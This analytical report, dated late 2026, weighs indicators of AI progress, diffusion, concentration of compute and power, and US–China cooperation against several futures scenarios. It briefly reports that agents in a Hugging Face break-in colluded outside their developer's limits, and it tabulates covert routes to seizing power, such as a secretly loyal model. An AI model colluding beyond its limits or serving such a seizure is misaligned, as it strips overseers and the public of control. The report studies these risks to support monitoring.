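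In early 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the time horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up, and a year later two forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months.

The 12-hour figure for February 2026 is close to the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Extrapolating from the February figure to December gives about 32 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 68 hours if it doubles every four.

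METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

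The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

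*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, so part of the rapid growth that followed came from crossing this easy range. This does not explain the growth from 30 minutes to 12 hours.

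The original tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. The people METR timed resembled new contractors, who take longer than employees who already know the project. METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. A long horizon therefore shows that AI can do long technical tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can do a job.

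### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks. A plain average would mislead, because 40 per cent on a hard test can show more ability than 90 per cent on an easy one, and few models have taken every test. The index instead uses a statistical model that estimates a capability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each test, by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores:

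expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−slope × (capability − difficulty)</sup>)

If the slope were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty would score 50 per cent. A model 10 points more capable would score 73 per cent, and one 30 points more capable would score 95 per cent. Once the best models are far above a test's difficulty, the test barely distinguishes between them, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

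Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain amounts to about four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record within days.

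The statistical model determines the size of a point. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. Going from 164 to 174 may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 154 to 164. This matters for claims that progress is accelerating, because they compare gains at different points on the scale.

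The index can also rise without a matching gain in useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for employees. That result fits Slow Burn and the normal technology view better than the index alone does, although it covers only one organisation's work.

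### Whether the mathematics of 2026 fits Slow Burn

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI outperforms experts by 2030 in fields where answers are easy to check but still has limited ability to produce novel insights. At the bottom of the Government Office for Science's capability scale, AI supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on its own.

Mathematical results from late 2026 are hard to reconcile with this description. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic published its own refutation that month and said an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem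 about the shapes of spaces, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

Proofs are easier to check than most research. A computer can verify a proof written in a suitable formal language, so developers can train a model on a vast number of problems and reward it for each correct proof. This helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, but the results can still be original. In July the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample, found with AI, to another famous conjecture in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. He noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

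Taken literally, Slow Burn's description of 2030 is already wrong about mathematics. Limiting the weakness it describes to fields where answers can't be checked quickly would fix the error. The rest of the scenario would still hold, because few jobs consist of proving theorems and Slow Burn's economic effects depend on reliability, law and public opinion.

People had also posed these conjectures and recognised their importance. Choosing a question that deserves years of work is a different skill, and METR's request for new evaluations came closer to testing it. The evidence against Slow Burn would be stronger if scientists in a laboratory field adopted a research direction proposed by an AI and their experiments supported it.

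Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence on the capability crux to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If the resulting models handle unfamiliar problems robustly, that would support the view that current methods are sufficient. The money for such runs is available. According to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending this year, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Much of this will serve customers, so the total does not show how much any training run costs. It is also uncertain evidence of what the companies believe, since a firm may spend heavily just because it fears falling behind a rival.

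### How much AI research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks they were given in its own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The October success rate was 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

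These figures bear more directly on the takeoff crux than any public benchmark does, because they concern real work at a frontier company. But OpenAI chose the categories and estimated the success rates itself. The success rate will also understate progress if researchers hand over more difficult tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to hand over only suitable tasks.

How much agents speed up research depends on their success rate and on how long people spend checking their results and redoing the failures. Suppose a team gives agents 100 three-hour tasks, which would take people 300 hours, and then spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures from scratch (the number of tasks and the checking time are invented). Checking takes 50 hours. At March's success rate of 23 per cent, redoing the 77 failures takes another 231 hours, so the team works only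 1.07 times as fast as it would without agents. At October's rate of 46 per cent, redoing the 54 failures takes 162 hours, and the team works 1.4 times as fast.

Even that gain is in research labour, which is only one input to better AI. The team still has to wait for computing power to run experiments, and new ideas may become harder to find. If a field needs twice as much research effort each year to keep improving at the same rate, AI that doubles the effort each year will only keep progress steady. Sarma and colleagues therefore caution that rising automation may be what companies need to maintain the current pace, rather than a sign of an imminent takeoff.

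### Measuring the effect on progress

Several easily available measures exaggerate AI's effect on productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Staff surveys are little better. In a 2025 METR experiment described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now old, but the gap is still a reason to doubt surveys. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed.

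A standard test would give everyone the same work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

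METR assigned the models at random, so a preference for one of them cannot explain the difference. If METR repeats the test with each new model, it can link the results into a series. But the test covers only one task, with an easily measured result, and it compares two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

A more ambitious approach is to measure the output directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as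 fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the case for acceleration is also weaker for released models alone, which could show a single jump in capability with no lasting change of pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

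METR's conclusion would put Anthropic roughly on the schedule of *AI 2027*. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. The scenario's forecasters assumed that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress. On that assumption, algorithms would have to be improving 2.6 times as fast as they would without AI. In *AI 2027* the leading company's algorithmic speedup is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup implies an algorithmic speedup from AI of about 1.5 to 4.2. The low end would put Anthropic most of a year behind the scenario, and the high end would put it ahead.

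Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that the company had redacted material. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

Whether Anthropic's models have reached the company's own warning level is open to dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

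### Revenue and business use

For the diffusion crux, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether firms use AI beyond their first pilot projects. According to the Government Office for Science, ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million by late 2025. However, user counts do not show how much each person uses AI. AI companies' revenue is a better measure of use, because heavy users usually pay more.

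Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year.

This apparent acceleration in total revenue could happen without any company growing faster than before. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third. An observer would have to track each company separately to detect a real acceleration.

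Much of the demand comes from programmers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Software firms can adopt these tools quickly because they already work on computers and can test the code the tools write. Such rapid growth could occur even in Slow Burn, where adoption is concentrated in well-resourced technology, finance and professional firms. Heavy spending by hospitals, schools and small manufacturers would be better evidence for Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy.

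### Productivity and jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. The lack of a surge in productivity fits Slow Burn and the normal technology view.

Ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth could easily hide a modest benefit from AI. As an invented example, suppose AI saves 5 per cent of working time in jobs that make up a fifth of all hours worked, and people use that time to produce more. Output per hour would rise by about 1 per cent in total, or a third of a percentage point a year if the gain were spread over three years.

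Measured productivity can also stay flat or dip before it rises, because firms must first reorganise, as factories did for electricity. Economists call this a productivity J-curve. Sarma and colleagues think it makes the disagreement over how fast AI will spread hard to resolve step by step. Weak figures today fit both a technology that will never matter much and the early years of one that will. People who expect rapid diffusion add that today's figures are weak evidence about systems able to solve their own deployment problems.

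Employment data show a larger change, but its cause is unclear. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to firms hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and suggest AI as a possible cause.

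Given the timing, something other than AI probably began the American decline, although AI could have prolonged it. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and AI could do little office work on its own. Research on Denmark that Sarma and colleagues cite found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. The estimate also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate.

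Reduced hiring fits the Slow Burn scenario, in which job losses fall on junior roles or appear only as fewer vacancies. But it could equally be the first stage of Transformation Economy or Take-Off, in which the large workforce shifts begin in 2029. To connect the drop in hiring to AI, researchers would need to show that it is largest in the occupations where firms use AI most, and that it grew as the tools improved. Layoffs of experienced staff in those occupations would be stronger evidence against Slow Burn.

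### The readings in December 2026

The table lists the scenarios that each reading favours. Most readings favour them only slightly, because the British futures diverge mainly after 2028. The thresholds in the last column are illustrative. A single strong model can raise the time horizon, the Epoch index and the estimate for Anthropic together, so those three rows are not independent.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Scenarios favoured | Reading that would count against them |
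|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | About 12 hours in February 2026; some abilities still improving exponentially in November | *AI 2027* and Take-Off, weakly | Little or no increase during 2027 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend | *AI 2027* and Take-Off, weakly | A gain of less than 14 points over the next year |
| New mathematics | AI settled major open problems in autumn 2026 | The three faster British futures over Slow Burn and Open Frontier | No comparable discoveries by 2028 in fields without quick checks |
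| Judgement and everyday work | No useful AI-designed evaluations; none of six models met Epoch AI's employee standard | Slow Burn, Open Frontier and normal technology | Experts adopt research directions that AI proposed |
| Capital spending on AI | Up to about $740 billion planned by four companies for 2026 | All futures with continued progress | Large cuts, or $10 billion training runs that bring little improvement |
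| Research tasks completed unaided at OpenAI | 46 per cent in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March | *AI 2027* and Take-Off | A plateau near 50 per cent, or a further rise without faster progress |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About 2 times the earlier rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | *AI 2027* and Take-Off | A repeat assessment that finds 1.3 or less |
| Frontier AI companies' revenue | Growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026 | Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, weakly | Growth below 2-fold, or spending still concentrated in software |
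| US output per hour | Up 2.1 per cent over the year | Slow Burn and normal technology, weakly | Growth above 4 per cent for two years |
| US white-collar jobs | 1.5 million below trend, through reduced hiring | Slow Burn, very weakly | Widespread layoffs of experienced staff in jobs where firms use AI most |

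## Indicators of who holds power

The pace of AI progress is a poor guide to who controls it, because AI could advance as fast under one company as under ten. To tell an American national project from a crowded race, observers need to know who has the computing power, how many developers are near the frontier, how far behind open-weight models are, and how much better companies' internal models are than the ones they sell. A market with ten suppliers could still leave most people with no say, so other indicators cover governments, workers and the AI systems themselves.

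### Who has the computing power

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter of what manufacturers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company.

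AI computing power looks less concentrated when counted by user. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. The table shows the estimates for those five, in H100-equivalents, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

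| Developer | Median, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

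The squared shares add up to 0.22. Competition regulators call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It equals 1 when one actor has everything and 1/n when n actors have equal shares, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal rivals that would produce the same score. Here that number is 4.5, so the five developers are close to evenly matched.

The index depends heavily on which users are counted and whether they are grouped by country. If OpenAI used 12.5 per cent of the world total and everyone outside the five used a tiny amount each, the index for the whole world would be about 0.04, equivalent to 23 equal users. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. Grouped by country, those two shares alone give 0.7<sup>2</sup> + 0.15<sup>2</sup> = 0.51,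 or about two equal countries. All five developers in the table are American, so the index by country among them is 1.

The index also does not account for contracts. Google supplies some of Anthropic's computing power. If Google could use this to direct Anthropic's work, the two should count as one, and the index for the five would rise from 0.22 to 0.32.

### How far China is behind in hardware

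Estimates of the American hardware lead range from about 5 to 25 times because they compare different things. The national totals that Tao cites differ by a factor of about five. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares single sites and finds a factor of 14. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the total computing power of the chips each company produces and finds a factor of about 25.

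Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimate the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2 if the figure for that site is exact.

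The computing capacity of a single site matters most for a very large training run, which is easier to carry out in one place. A country's total capacity matters more for serving customers and running many experiments at once. Chip production affects future capacity, since a country that makes far fewer chips than its rivals will fall further behind unless it can get them elsewhere.

Besides obtaining smuggled chips, Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian technology news article citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, some 12 times the capacity of Horinger, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

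That forecast is probably now too high. In November the US Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to American chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Since 19 November, data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for advanced chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Existing sites have 90 days to obtain one (Parekh, *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*, 2026). If rented capacity falls sharply in early 2027, that would be evidence that the United States can limit Chinese AI well beyond its own borders.

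### How many developers are near the frontier

In October, three American companies were within three months of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score of 169 and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. At 14 points a year, that gap is about two and a half months of progress.

A month later the best score was 174, eight points above Argon's. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of seven months. But Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models have trailed the frontier since January by an average of eight points, or four months, which implies a much faster recent pace. An analyst who counts developers within six months of the frontier, and takes Argon as Google's best model, would therefore count two companies at the slower pace and three at the faster one. A new model from Google could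 also change the count overnight, so an average over a year is more informative than one day's reading.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier vary by skill and by model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long these models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity higher, at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

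How much open models' lag behind closed ones matters depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months and finds that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> = 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the best closed model had a 12-hour horizon, the best open one's would be about seven hours. A firm with ten-hour tasks would notice the difference, but one with two-hour tasks might hardly notice it.

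The evidence conflicts on whether this lag will shrink. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, finds that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Parekh, relaying a report in The Information, writes that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek put the American lead over China at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if American companies completely prevented distillation, the training of a model on another model's outputs. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also relied heavily on rented chips outside China. The short lag of 2026 may therefore depend heavily on access to model outputs and chips that the United States is now restricting.

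All of these lags are measured from released models. If a frontier company's internal model is three months (an invented figure) ahead of its product, an open-weight model four months behind the product is seven months behind the frontier. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long these abilities existed before the public could use them. The best measure would be the number of days between a model's first internal use and its release, but usually only the developer knows when internal use began.

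### Cheap models can spread while the frontier narrows

Many American firms now use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for much of the work. A report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day by August. That was twice what OpenAI was processing for other firms' software at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume has probably grown since.

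The cost of competing at the frontier is rising, and few companies could raise as much as the largest spenders. According to Fortune, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) adds up the future commitments of these four companies and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years.

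AI for ordinary uses can become widely available while the most advanced capabilities stay with a few companies. A hotel chain might have dozens of suppliers for a booking assistant, even if only two or three companies could build a model that finds new weaknesses in cryptography. The price of ordinary use and how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier are useful indicators of whether hotels will pay monopoly prices. Computing power and internal models at the frontier are better indicators of the risk of a coup or a decisive military advantage.

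Open weights also make customers less dependent on their suppliers. Airbnb can keep running a model it has downloaded even if relations with China collapse, whereas an American supplier can cut off a customer in Europe, as in CFG's Silicon blackmail. But a firm that needs regular improvements still depends on someone to release the next model. The committee chairs also warn that removing Chinese models later would take years.

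The readings are evidence against any scenario that already has a clear front-runner. CFG requires a lead of at least a year over every competitor, and in RAND's New '90s foreign developers trail by more than a year. Even the nine-month gap that DeepSeek's researchers feared would be too small for either. The British scenarios are harder to tell apart, because the spread of cheap models fits Open Frontier while the narrow frontier fits Transformation Economy.

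### What officials can make developers do

The cryptography episode is rare evidence of how much power the American government has over frontier companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the National Security Agency (NSA) they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

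The accounts conflict. In their joint statement, the companies do not mention a pause. They defend the research as a way to give defenders time and argue that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed having asked for a pause. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration, so his account and the NSA's could both be accurate if the request came from another office.

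A request is little evidence of who holds power unless someone refuses it. The companies restricted access to their findings, withheld their methods and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but they might have done much of this anyway, since publishing an attack on internet security would harm their own customers. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which would be much stronger evidence of control. But he does not name the models, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or whether the developers objected.

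The episode also shows that the government depends on the companies, which made the discoveries and chose to report them. The chip rule is a clearer example of state power because it is public and binding, and companies that break it face penalties. Bills that would give the government explicit power to block dangerous models are still before Congress.

Barnett and Scher expected governments to step in once private AI could help design weapons. Secret vetting of models would fit that move away from their Light-Touch scenario, but it is still far from a US National Project. Better indicators of a National Project would be officials choosing what a company trains, or the government assigning one company's computing power to another.

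### Workers' share of income

Employees received 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half. This is relevant to the gradual disempowerment scenario, in which people lose influence as firms and governments need their labour less.

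Labour's share of national income can fall without any gain to the owners of AI companies. The rest of national income includes self-employed people's earnings, rent, interest, some taxes and depreciation, which is the value that equipment loses as it ages. AI chips lose value quickly. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 50 is pay and 17 is depreciation (invented figures). If new data centres add 1 to both income and depreciation, labour's share falls from 50 to 49.5 per cent, although nobody has become richer at workers' expense. Labour's share of income after depreciation stays at 60 per cent.

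Labor's share of income could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher profits in other industries. A larger fall in industries that use AI heavily, after subtracting depreciation, would be evidence of a link. Even then, the share would measure how the gains are divided and would be only weak evidence about political power, since workers can lose income and keep their votes.

### Whether people can overrule AI systems

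*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and trade securities with little human involvement. It does not claim that AI is conscious or a person. It asks how much economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power each actor has.

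A bank that chooses software to decide loans still holds the power over them as long as it can practically replace the software. If the bank has dismissed everyone who understood lending, and switching the system off would halt its business for months, its formal authority gives it much less control. A useful indicator is therefore how quickly an organisation could notice a bad decision by its AI, reverse it and carry on without the system. A regulator could require firms to test this in drills, much as hospitals test backup generators, and to publish the results.

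Developers can also lose control of their own AI agents. METR's August 2026 investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face found that agents had worked together outside the limits their developer had set. Such an incident shows that controls failed once, but analysts can learn more from the trend in incidents per agent in use. If incidents doubled while the number of agents grew tenfold, the average agent would have become safer, even though the public faced more danger.

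Governments may be unable to compensate for a missing capability when they respond to a loss of control over AI. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 government capabilities rated, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. The ratings are tentative, but they suggest checking the weakest capability as well as the average.

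### What experts expect

Expert panels show more about what people fear than about what is likely. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other specialists in mid-2024. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55 per cent of first-round respondents named concentration of power, 46 per cent named disinformation and 41 per cent named algorithmic discrimination.

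Only 22 people answered that round, so the 55 per cent is 12 people, two more than for disinformation. Two of the 22 came from industry. The study used a form of the Delphi method, but Ojanen and colleagues did not ask the panel to revise its first answers, and seven of the 19 people in the second round were new. The 55 per cent is therefore an ordinary survey result rather than a view tested by debate. The panel also thought the policies it most wanted, such as more public participation, were less likely to happen.

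Forecasts about hardware are easier to score. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 104,000 H100-equivalents around 22 December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Somala and Bye consider Huawei unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Analysts can check these forecasts against new satellite images and sales figures, but cannot tell from them who will decide how the chips are used.

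### Signs of a seizure that outsiders would miss

Many early steps towards seizing power would happen inside a company or a government office. Several would also look like sensible precautions, so seeing them would be very weak evidence that someone was trying to seize power. The table gives examples based on the routes that Davidson and colleagues describe.

| Early sign | Harmless explanation | Evidence that could tell them apart |
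|---|---|---|
| A company limits its best model to a few people | Protection against theft | Records of who used the model and for what |
| A model is secretly loyal to one person | The model appears to work normally | Training records and tests by independent researchers |
| A company moves computing power to a secret project | Ordinary research priorities | Logs of what the chips are running |
| Officials privately ask a company to withhold a model | Protection of national security | The text of the request, with review by a court or legislature |
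| A government replaces civil servants with AI | Savings | The instructions that decide whom the AI obeys |

The cryptography findings fit the first row. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to them for a good reason, but a group that wanted to keep a powerful capability to itself would do the same. According to VandeHei, the discussions with the government began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The public learned of the discussions mainly because the participants decided to issue a warning.

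Satellite images don't help with any of the five. Cottier and Bye could tell from them that cooling fans at Horinger were turning, but not what the chips were computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs something like banks' identity checks to know who is renting computing power. Such checks would reveal a suspicious customer of a cloud company, but not a company that misused its own data centre.

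## Indicators of cooperation between states and companies

A government that wants an agreement on AI and one that is stalling while it races will both praise cooperation in public, so their speeches are poor evidence of what they intend. Steps that would set back a government bent on racing are better evidence.

### Cheap and costly signs

An action is a useful indicator of cooperation if it is riskier for a government that is cheating than for an honest one. A summit takes a lot of money and effort, but no more from a dishonest government than from an honest one. Inspections take up some of an honest government's time and perhaps expose a few commercial secrets, whereas a government with a hidden training run could lose the run and its reputation. A government racing to develop AI is therefore much less likely to accept inspections than to attend a summit.

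Suppose an observer sees a 10 per cent chance that the United States and China will negotiate a slowdown before 2030, and otherwise expects a race (all figures in this example are invented). A joint statement on AI safety has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if a slowdown is coming and a 70 per cent chance if it is not, so seeing one raises the observer's estimate of a slowdown only from 10 to 12.5 per cent. Inspections of each other's data centres by the end of 2028 have a 40 per cent chance if a slowdown is coming and a 2 per cent chance if it is not, so seeing them would raise the estimate from 10 to 69 per cent. Their absence would lower it only to about 6 per cent, because inspections might not have started by then even if a slowdown was coming.

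The table runs from the cheapest sign to the costliest.

| Sign | Cost to a government that means to race | Position between the United States and China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Almost nothing | Several, mostly about human control of AI |
| Regular talks | Officials' time and some risk of revealing plans | Begun in September |
| Shared incident reports | Embarrassment, and a rival who learns its weaknesses | Agreed in principle, without public criteria |
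| Inspections | Exposure of hidden projects | None |
| Binding limits on training | The lead it is racing for | None |

The order can change with circumstances. An incident report reveals little if the other government has already discovered the break-in, and a statement carries more risk if voters would punish a leader for going back on it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

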